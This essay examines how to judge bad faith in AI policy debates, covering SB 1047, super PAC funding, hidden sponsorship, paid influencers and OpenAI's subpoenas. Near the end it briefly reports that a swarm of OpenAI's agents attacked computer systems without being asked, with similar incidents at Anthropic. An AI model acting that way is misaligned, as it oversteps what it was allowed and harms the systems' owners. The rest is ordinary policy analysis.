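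Shackel would allow some accusations against groups. In his post on Practical Ethics, he rejected the defence that different people made the bold claim and the modest one when all of them declare adherence to the same doctrine. People who sign a joint statement meet that condition for what the statement says. But "safety advocate" and "accelerationist" are loose labels for people who want roughly similar policies, and adopting one doesn't commit a person to everything said by others who share it.

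Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run the AI company Mechanize, whose work their critics say will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they concede that no single text unifies the AI safety community, and choose to answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the nearest thing to a canonical case. Answering the book is fair to Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote it, but a safety advocate who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent isn't retreating from its claim, because she never made it.

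It is harder to decide whether statements from people at the same company should count as coming from one speaker. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) sets a remark by OpenAI's top strategist, who called the state-by-state route to regulation "reverse federalism", beside the OpenAI president's funding of a super PAC that supports federal law overriding state law. A super PAC is a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Comparing these two people is more reasonable than comparing two strangers, since both are senior figures at OpenAI. But a company's president can also donate personally, so an accuser would need evidence that the donation expressed OpenAI's position before treating the two as one speaker.

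### Safety advocates: "prepare" and "everyone dies"

The charge against safety advocates would be that they tell the public AI will kill everyone and then, when challenged, say only that it is a risk worth preparing for. Fortune's August 2026 op-ed *Congress needs an AI framework now* contains both large and small claims. It describes every day lost as "a threat to not only American interests, but humanity itself", and asks Congress for a federal framework, a modest request compared with such a danger.

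The test stops at the third step because both statements appear in the same text, where readers can see them together, and nobody has retreated from either. The statements also address different questions. Someone who believes humanity is in danger could ask for a framework because it is the most Congress might pass. A critic could reasonably say that the proposal is too small for the danger, or that a day's delay matters less than the op-ed suggests, but these are objections to the op-ed's argument rather than evidence of bad faith.

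Yudkowsky and Soares's words offer even less evidence of bad faith. Their book's title makes about as bold a claim as possible, and MIRI's demand for a halt or strict controls is what people who believed that claim would ask for. They have no obvious modest claim to retreat to. Barnett and colleagues complain that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. If they are right, the book's argument is weak, but sincere people often make weak arguments.

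The motte-and-bailey charge is also hard to prove against anyone who thinks in probabilities. A speaker who sees a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone can tell a Senate committee that the risk is worth preparing for, and tell a podcast that everyone could die, without changing her estimate. The charge fails if she gives both audiences the same number, but it succeeds if she tells the podcast that extinction is nearly certain, tells the committee that she meant only that the subject deserves study, and returns to near certainty on the next podcast.

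### Accelerationists: "one federal standard" and no rules

Critics accuse accelerationists of wanting no binding rules at all, but saying when challenged that they only want one federal standard in place of fifty state ones. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a good candidate for testing this charge because it has published so much on the subject. In a February 2025 interview for Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI*, its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argued that state-by-state rules burden start-ups, and wanted regulators to stay well away from the development of models.

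That summer Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, the American Innovators Network, which lists a16z among its partners, promised to mobilise supporters in all 50 states behind what it called a temporary pause. The Center for American Progress explains that federal preemption replaces state laws with federal ones, whereas a moratorium only suspends the states' authority for a time, without requiring a federal standard. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the 2025 provision would have virtually eliminated targeted state regulation and "replaced it with nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

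In December 2025 the firm published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which says that Congress "can and should" design a framework to protect individuals and families. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's most prestigious VC pitches AI regulatory ideas to Congress* reports that its proposals include a ban on children under 13 using AI without a parent's permission and a rule that fraud committed with AI is still fraud.

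Perault had argued for a federal law months before the vote, so a16z didn't invent that position after losing. The sequence still looks like a retreat, because a16z's coalition backed a pause with nothing to replace the state rules and lost badly, and the firm then made a milder proposal. But the call for a pause came from a coalition, in a statement that also endorsed "a principled role for both state and federal policymakers". LawAI's account also suggests an ordinary political reason for the milder proposal, because after the vote any new moratorium would probably need substantive federal policy attached to have a realistic chance. To complete the test, an accuser would have to find a16z going back to a moratorium with no federal policy attached, without a new argument for it.

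In the summer of 2025 the coalition was willing to accept an end to state rules with no guarantee of federal ones, which is some evidence of its priorities. A critic could fairly ask a16z whether it would also accept federal rules that left state laws in force. It would be less fair to attribute to a16z the "strong support" for the moratorium that the National Venture Capital Association declared in its *State AI Moratorium Letter* (2025).

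Another two statements seem to conflict but are compatible. Perault wanted regulators kept away from model development, while a16z's *Setting the agenda for global AI leadership* says that the federal government should take responsibility for laws on "the design, construction, and performance of AI models". The second statement is about which level of government should make such laws, so someone who hopes Congress will make very few could still agree with it.

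President Trump's wording has been steadier. In July 2025 he called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states" (quoted in Thierer's testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*). In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), and a month later he issued an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also directed officials to draft legislative recommendations, and the National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes the framework that the White House then released. Trump never promised a heavy standard, and by calling it "minimally burdensome" he was open that it would be light, though people can still argue that a light standard is worthless.

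In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would combine federal rules with a ban on state ones. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) says, "That ban is the heart of this proposal. The rest is wrapping," but grants that the draft has worthwhile provisions. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, agrees that the ban makes the draft harmful as written, but calls it the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed. Sponsors who wanted only the ban might still have written a good framework, since a ban on its own had already failed, so the bill's text is poor evidence of what its sponsors wanted most.

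### The claim that SB 1047 would jail founders

A claim can also be false from the start, without the speaker shifting between positions. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The 3 July version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) required each developer to certify its compliance every year, "under penalty of perjury", with the signature of its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certificate had to describe the harms that a model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations,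 and to versions of them retrained on a large scale.

Roughly 140 AI start-ups signed a letter by the start-up incubator Y Combinator opposing the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. The letter said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, dated 1 July, called this "categorically false", because perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, which excludes a wrong prediction made in good faith.

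Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) sides with Wiener, listing the perjury claim among the four most significant misrepresentations by the bill's opponents. It notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury because intent is hard to prove. It also reports a fairer version of the worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a developer. Before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, legislators had replaced the perjury clause with the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government.

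Other opponents repeated the claim in stronger and weaker forms. The Nation (2024) reported a warning that start-up founders could go to jail for "innocent paperwork mistakes". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, mentioned Wiener's denial but insisted that the text was clear, and suggested that developers might face a perjury investigation after a stranger misused their model. *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, complained that the duties were unclear and correctly added that perjury could lead to jail. a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* said that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency, which is true if the misrepresentation is deliberate.

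Y Combinator and a16z are separate firms, but Wiener addressed his letter to both, and a reader who treats them as one side will see a bold claim from the first and a retreat by the second. The reply a16z (2024) sent on 2 August comes close to the pattern by itself. In it, a16z defends only the statement that the bill would impose civil "and in some cases criminal liability", and grants that perjury "requires purposeful conduct". It then argues that the certificate requires such imprecise judgements that officers might be prosecuted for leaving out some dire consequence, however unlikely. Because a16z gave an argument for returning to the bolder claim, the last step of the test is missing. The argument is weak, since an officer who honestly leaves out a remote danger doesn't know that his certificate is false.

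Y Combinator's sentence was wrong, but that doesn't show anyone there knew it. Someone without legal training could read that a company must list possible harms "under penalty of perjury" and conclude that missing one is a crime. The start-ups that signed may have relied on Y Combinator's reading. Motivated reasoning is also likely, since everyone involved had reasons to believe the worst of the bill. Brookings says that related claims that the bill would burden small developers demonstrate "a misunderstanding" of it.

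Repeating a claim after it has been corrected is better evidence that the speaker knows it is false. After Wiener's letter, Y Combinator had no excuse for not knowing the legal point, so repeating the sentence in August would count against it far more than writing it in June. Even then, a speaker might have read the correction and rejected it. The Chamber of Progress told its readers about Wiener's denial and cited the clause it relied on, which someone trying to deceive them would be unlikely to do. Private messages admitting that the claim was false would settle the matter much faster.

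*Lies and deception*, which Lovely wrote with a co-author during the campaign, infers motive directly from falsity. It accuses a16z of "outright lies" and concludes that people who ought to know better chose their profits over the truth. Its only evidence for this in the case of the jail claim is that the claim was untrue. It also describes how other mistaken claims about the bill spread from a16z through a well-known scientist and members of Congress to Nancy Pelosi, whose opposition OpenAI then cited. The people who repeated these claims each had a reputable source, so they could easily have believed them.

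Lovely's best evidence concerns an older claim. In November 2023, a16z told President Biden that the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that people can't see how they reach their outputs, had been "resolved". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted the claim but still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline months afterwards. Lovely calls the retraction "confessing the lie", although a retraction admits only to an error. The pinned post is more suspicious, because someone who had accepted the correction would normally take the claim down. He might have forgotten it, but that is less likely for a post at the top of his page.

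Wiener's letter also contained an error. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Under the 3 July text, the attorney general could sue to enforce any provision, and the financial penalties didn't depend on a catastrophe. According to Brookings, a later amendment that Anthropic had requested limited such suits to cases where critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Wiener wrote the bill, so he was better placed than Y Combinator to know what it said. He may have been simplifying, or describing how he expected officials to use the law. Anyone who accepts either explanation for his error can't treat the falsity of the jail claim as proof that Y Combinator lied.

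Wiener's next AI bill, SB 53 of 2025, recognised the distinction. According to a California Assembly analysis, its ban on false or misleading statements was amended to exempt those that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. It also dropped liability for catastrophic harm, which opponents had attacked in 2024. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reports that the industry lobbied against the bill anyway, with complaints that had "shifted to match the updated bill". This suggests that liability was never the industry's only objection, but a different bill attracts different complaints. Critics would have had much better grounds for suspicion if a firm had promised in 2024 to support a bill without liability and then opposed this one.

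## Funding records and hidden sponsorship

When critics can't show an opponent is insincere from his words, they often ask who pays him. Suppose a think tank attacks an AI bill, and a reporter then discovers a donation from a chip company. The donation gives the think tank a conflict of interest, because the company would lose money under the bill. If the think tank kept the donation secret, it also misled readers who took it for a disinterested source. Neither the donation nor the secrecy shows that the money changed what the think tank said. Its staff may have opposed such bills for years, which may be why the company donated. Even if the money changed their minds, they may sincerely believe the new view, which would be motivated reasoning.

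### What sponsors do to drug trials

Researchers have measured the influence of money most thoroughly in medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, which is to estimate the effect of industry funding by comparing the results of industry-funded trials with those of other trials in the same area. This works because most trial reports declare who paid, and trials in one area are often similar enough to compare.

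In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers on industry sponsorship for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Trials sponsored by a product's maker were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), though Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this as low in quality. The conclusions of sponsored trials also matched their results less often than those of other trials did.

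Sponsored trials did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment), so careless methods don't explain the difference. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways for a sponsor to influence a trial, including how it frames the question, which results it reports and how it words the conclusions. For example, a company could compare its drug with too small a dose of a rival's in an otherwise faultless trial.

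An average effect can't prove that a particular researcher acted in bad faith. Suppose half of independent trials favor the product. With a ratio of 1.27, about 64 per cent of sponsored trials would. Of every 64 favorable sponsored trials, about 50 would have come out that way anyway, and the other 14 would have done so because of the sponsor. The funding statement doesn't show which 14. The true number may also be smaller, because companies may choose to test the drugs most likely to work. And the researchers who ran those 14 trials may have reported honestly on a question the sponsor chose.

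According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favored the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Someone who discarded all sponsored research to avoid the bias would therefore miss many drugs that work.

The same research would be much harder to do on AI policy. Advocates don't always declare their funding, and a think tank's report has no standard outcome like a patient's recovery. Donors can also choose think tanks whose staff already agree with them, so donors' and recipients' views would match closely even if money never changed anyone's mind. A better test would follow one group over time to see whether its position changed after it received a grant, or whether it ever contradicted its funder.

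### Leading the Future's donors and vendors

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The total includes donors on both sides of the regulation debate. The largest recipient was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict rules on AI. The network was open about its main backers. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) describes its launch in August 2025, when its founders included a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its stated plan was to oppose candidates it considered unsupportive of AI.

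In May, Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog on election spending, sent the Federal Election Commission (FEC) a complaint that lists the sums. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a16z, gave $25 million each, and their firm gave $50 million. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. These donors have an obvious financial stake in AI, and they disclosed their donations as the law requires. The Brockmans' donations leave some ambiguity because the couple gave in a personal capacity, which let OpenAI say that it was staying out of the midterms.

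Leading the Future gave $10 million each to American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats. American Mission then paid 94.4 per cent of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid 96.8 per cent of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies were formed on the same day in October 2025, listed mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and had no website, yet they supposedly supplied everything from television advertising to text messages. In its complaint, Campaign Legal Center argues that they were shell companies and that the super PACs broke the law by not naming the firms that did the work.

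The sums kept growing. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that by the end of October the network had routed more than $30 million through the new Delaware companies. It summarises *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis of the spending for The Intercept. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but that conflict of interest matters little here because anyone can look up the figures in federal filings.

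The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with the law, according to Birnbaum's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept but had earlier defended its methods as legal. As of late October, the FEC had not ruled on the complaint because it lacked the quorum it needs to act.

Even if the complaint is right, the network hid its contractors, not its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests the contractors may have wanted to avoid criticism for working against AI regulation, or pressure from politicians who expect them to serve only one party. Either explanation would make the filings misleading, but neither gives reason to think Andreessen doubts his own arguments against regulation.

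### Campaign ads about something else

The ads are better evidence of bad faith. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's money paid for ads with opposing messages about MAGA, Donald Trump's political movement. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas, American Mission promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

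Its main rival, Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI regulation, did the same. It funds one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, and their ads supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. None of the examples Koltai describes from either network mentions AI. NBC News had noticed the same omission in the year's first primaries. Koltai's study covers online video, so television and mail ads could differ.

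The networks' reasons for spending money on these ads aren't the reasons they give voters, which fits the definition of bad faith. An article on Common Dreams quotes the journalist Ryan Cooper's prediction that anything Leading the Future said would "almost certainly be dishonest", because groups with unpopular causes attack their enemies over unrelated issues. The examples support him about the hidden purpose, but they don't show that the ads are false, since one candidate may have opposed MAGA and another may support it. If the charge of bad faith is fair, it also applies to Public First Action.

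The ads are weak evidence of what either network believes about AI. Someone who sincerely thought that regulating AI would lead to deaths, or that failing to regulate it would, could decide that voters care more about Trump and run ads about him instead. Either kind of believer would also have a practical reason not to mention AI. Bot Mutiny cites a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three quarters said an AI super PAC's support would make them less likely to back a candidate. A rival super PAC that favors regulation commissioned the poll, so the figure may be somewhat high.

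Public First Action also makes the "one federal standard" charge against Leading the Future, saying that it privately fights all regulation. The record on New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, is mixed. An article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office says that Leading the Future supported the final act after the governor weakened it. But the group still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a legislator who had pushed for a tougher version and was running for Congress. This record is consistent with a group that accepts light rules and punishes people who seek heavier ones, or with one that wants no rules but saw that some were inevitable.

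### Paid influencers and the backlash against safety groups

Sponsors can also pay for or organise advocacy that looks spontaneous and independent, which is called astroturfing. WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* (2026) describes a video in which a lifestyle influencer told 1.4 million followers that America needed to invest in American-made AI. She labelled it an advertisement but didn't name the sponsor, Build American AI, which is Leading the Future's advocacy nonprofit. Nonprofits of this type can keep their donors secret, which is why critics call them "dark money" groups.

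Build American AI also supplied sample wording. One line, quoted by WIRED, begins, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". An influencer who reads this out misrepresents how she formed her opinion, and perhaps she has no opinion on the subject. The people who wrote the line may still sincerely fear China.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) describes a larger operation. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, concluded that companies or political groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles that mostly favored the AI industry. He looked for posts whose shortened links passed through the same tracking address before reaching the article. Several clues connected that address to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. Many of the links carried a tag with the firm's name, and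 a contract in an archived copy of its software set out fees for creators based on results such as clicks.

Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI, but most gave no sign of sponsorship. Urban Legend declined to comment, and three websites that had run some of the promoted articles did not respond.

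The shared tracking links are good evidence that influencers hid a commercial arrangement, because unpaid enthusiasts would rarely all use one marketing firm's links. They are weaker evidence of who the clients were, because a link doesn't show who paid for a campaign. Dowdell inferred some of the clients from whose articles or interests a campaign promoted. The campaigns also didn't all serve one side. Many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", but three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI.

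In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, which the same publication ran two months earlier, Johnston (2026) tried to trace a wave of attacks on safety advocates that followed an Anthropic employee's widely read resignation. With the help of AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets through keyword searches, identified dozens of accounts spreading the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". He concluded that accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had generated and amplified much of the criticism.

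Johnston's method can't measure how much of the criticism came from the industry, because he chose the accounts because they took part in it. The sudden rise in posts is also weak evidence of coordination, since people who independently dislike safety advocates would all have reacted to the same news. Some of the most prominent participants, including a16z and Leading the Future, have well-known positions and had no need to hide them. Johnston himself notes that commentators with no known industry ties also posted heavily.

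Tyler Johnston also founded the Midas Project, the watchdog group that Model Republic is part of. The group campaigns for more openness from AI companies and has been in a legal dispute with OpenAI, so it is a party to the argument it reports on. Readers can set that aside when they check Dowdell's links, because Model Republic has published the data, but it matters more when Johnston decides which tweets count as part of a campaign.

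### The money behind safety groups

Johnston accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to tell the public about AI risk and that they deserve scepticism too. Much of the money comes from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. It has also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Congress and federal agencies, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters in newsrooms. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's main donors, was an early investor in Anthropic.

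Critics therefore have grounds to ask about conflicts of interest. They have much weaker grounds for calling these grants hidden, because Open Philanthropy listed them on its website. Still, a lobbyist who meets a Horizon fellow in a Senate office might not learn who funds her unless somebody tells him. The grants also don't show that the money changed what a researcher or reporter thinks, since donors may choose people who already agree with them.

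Public First Action has disclosed less about its donors than Leading the Future. Anthropic announced that it had given Public First Action $20 million on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections, and its donations later reached $40 million. But Public First Action also sends money to super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concluded that, since Anthropic's money could not be used for this, at least $5.5 million of it must have come from other donors, whom the group had not named. Leading the Future named everyone who gave to its super PAC, although Build American AI is as free as Public First Action to keep its donors secret.

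By November the amount had grown to $24.3 million, according to Koltai's figures, which show Public First Action sending its three super PACs $1 million, $15.4 million and $7.9 million. If Anthropic's restriction covers all its donations, the whole sum came from other donors, and voters who saw the ads couldn't find out who most of them were. The restriction also separates Anthropic from the elections less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's staff and research, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigning.

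Public First Action declined, as a general policy, to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Other political groups do the same. But Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top issue in AI policy, so it is open to a charge of hypocrisy. Transformer adds that openness about AI models and openness about campaign donations serve different purposes. A donor could sincerely want AI companies to publish their safety tests and still prefer to remain anonymous.

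Anthropic's stake is publicly known, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also openly gave $1 million of his own money to the network. The donations give little support to the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology would also fund people who wanted to regulate it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed evidence from at least seven nonprofits that opposed its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, to find out whether they had a hidden sponsor. It suspected that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who was suing to stop the change, was behind some of the nonprofits opposing it. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary, who told a newspaper that the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

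OpenAI's subpoenas covered much more than Musk's donations. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that the company wanted the Midas Project to name all its funders, with dates and amounts, and to hand over its documents on OpenAI's structure. The company also asked Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on California's SB 53, for all its communications about that bill. Another group reported a similar request about SB 1047.

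Little evidence supported the suspicion for most of the groups. Particle News reports that six of the seven had no part in the lawsuit, and that the seventh, which had filed a brief, denied any contact with Musk. The Midas Project, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation all denied that he funded them. Johnston pointed out that his group's public tax form showed an income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, so any funding from Musk would have been small. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, but that donation was public and ten years old.

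Field's account contains no evidence that Musk was paying for any of the groups' campaigns. This doesn't fully clear them, because Johnston, for one, avoided handing over everything OpenAI had requested. But OpenAI could have started by asking only about Musk and reading the tax forms. A judge who had earlier allowed OpenAI to look into some of Musk's plans said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was seeking.

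OpenAI made a more specific charge against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked a California regulator to investigate the coalition for hidden ties to Musk and violations of lobbying law. According to ChainCatcher, OpenAI also alleged that the coalition might have invented its leaders' identities. If OpenAI could prove that, it would have a much stronger case than it had against Johnston, because sincere campaigners rarely use fake leaders.

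The nonprofits accused OpenAI of bad faith in return, saying it was using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring, so it was reasonable to ask who was behind them. His reply explains the questions about Musk, but it doesn't explain as well why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state safety bill. The breadth of the demand is some evidence of another purpose, but not proof, because lawyers often ask for too much in the hope of getting enough. The Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal costs.

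Whatever OpenAI intended, the suspicion caused trouble for the people under it. Encode saved thousands of dollars or more because its lawyers worked for free. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute.

OpenAI has also hidden its sponsorship. In *OpenAI Secretly Funded Child Safety Coalition Pushing AI Age Laws*, da Costa reports that the company pledged up to $10 million to a coalition campaigning for age checks on AI services in California, and that nonprofits in the coalition felt deceived when they learned of the funding. By the standard O'Leary applied to OpenAI's critics, the nonprofits should have known who was funding the campaign before they joined.

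### What concealment adds

An audience can't discount a message for the speaker's interest if that interest is hidden. The child-safety groups couldn't ask whether the proposed law suited OpenAI, because they didn't know OpenAI was involved. Concealment can also make one opinion look like many. If 80 influencers post the same message because one client paid them, their posts are no more evidence than the client's own statement would be, but readers who think the influencers are independent will give the posts far more weight.

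Hiding a sponsor is itself a deception when the audience would reasonably assume there isn't one and the sponsor relies on that mistake. An accuser can prove it from contracts or payment records, without guessing what anyone believes about AI. The accusation is weaker when a group openly declines to name its donors, as Public First Action does, because voters know they are missing something. It would be much stronger if a group falsely denied having a particular donor.

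Concealment is much weaker evidence about whether the sponsor believes the message. Barnes and colleagues found that audiences doubt claims from people with a financial stake, so even a sponsor with a true message has a reason to stay hidden. If 60 per cent of sponsors who disbelieve their message would conceal their role, and 40 per cent of those who believe it would too, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. An observer who discovers the concealment has good reason to stop taking the sponsor's word for things she can't check, since it has already deceived her once. But she would need much better evidence to accuse it publicly of not believing what it says about AI.

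## Testing sincerity by past statements, costs borne and independent agreement

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of the charge that AI warnings are a commercial ploy, in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle's writing about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers backed them because people who couldn't buy a legal drink would buy an illegal one. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He added that anyone who draws a salary or a grant for spreading panic about AI is probably a bootlegger.

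To judge whether a warning is sincere, it is useful to ask whether the speaker gave it before he had a stake in it, whether he has given up anything to act on it, and whether people without that stake agree. Pay is a poor test, since a sincere Baptist minister also draws a salary for preaching against drink.

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of bad faith. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had written that AI companies were growing powerful systems they did not fully understand. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The technology editor Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*,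 drew on long experience of corporate spin to conclude that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". But experienced judges of lying do hardly better than chance, so his impression is weak evidence.

### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 people inside the companies began giving much more alarming warnings. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints the posts in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment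 (getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed with him and put the risk above 10 per cent within the next decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

That weekend Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He wanted every leading company to let in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek some coordination with authoritarian states.

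Johnston found that some of the backlash came from accounts with ties to the AI industry. Some also came from people who want to restrain the industry. The digital rights group Fight for the Future said in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that nobody could really trust "these self-interested billionaires", but it still asked Congress for strict rules, provided that they didn't entrench the largest companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wanted regulation but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

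Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters that day. Coxon spoke at the protest, which called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened.

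### Hype, distraction or capture

People who call the warnings a ploy disagree about its purpose. Alexander (2026) separates three versions of the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and rejects all of them. The versions differ enough that evidence for one may count against another.

If a company warns about AI to create hype, we should expect it to stress what its product can do, say little about its failures, and stop the warnings once they begin to reduce sales or invite restrictions. Amodei's September essay fits this poorly, because it admits that incidents like the one at OpenAI had happened at Anthropic too, and few businesses want software that attacks other people's computers. On the other hand, investors may hear only that the technology is extremely powerful. Alexander replies that plots to use warnings as hype would be "incredibly dumb". Fight for the Future did use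 the companies' warnings to demand rules that the companies might not like, which supports him. But executives sometimes adopt bad plans, so they could have had such a plan even if it was likely to backfire.

If companies talk about extinction to distract the public from the harm AI does now, we would expect them to avoid mentioning that harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, notes that companies also express strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei warned of lasting job losses and suggested that taxes on relevant companies could pay for a basic income. Someone trying to distract the public from job losses would be unlikely to write that. He says less about harms such as plagiarism, so the charge could still hold for those.

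One would expect a company seeking regulatory capture to ask for rules that burden its rivals more than itself. In the June essay, Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power, and government power to block releases that posed unacceptable risks. The threshold would spare small start-ups, so the proposal would be a poor way to shut them out. The power to block releases would also apply to Anthropic, because it is one of the companies building the largest models.

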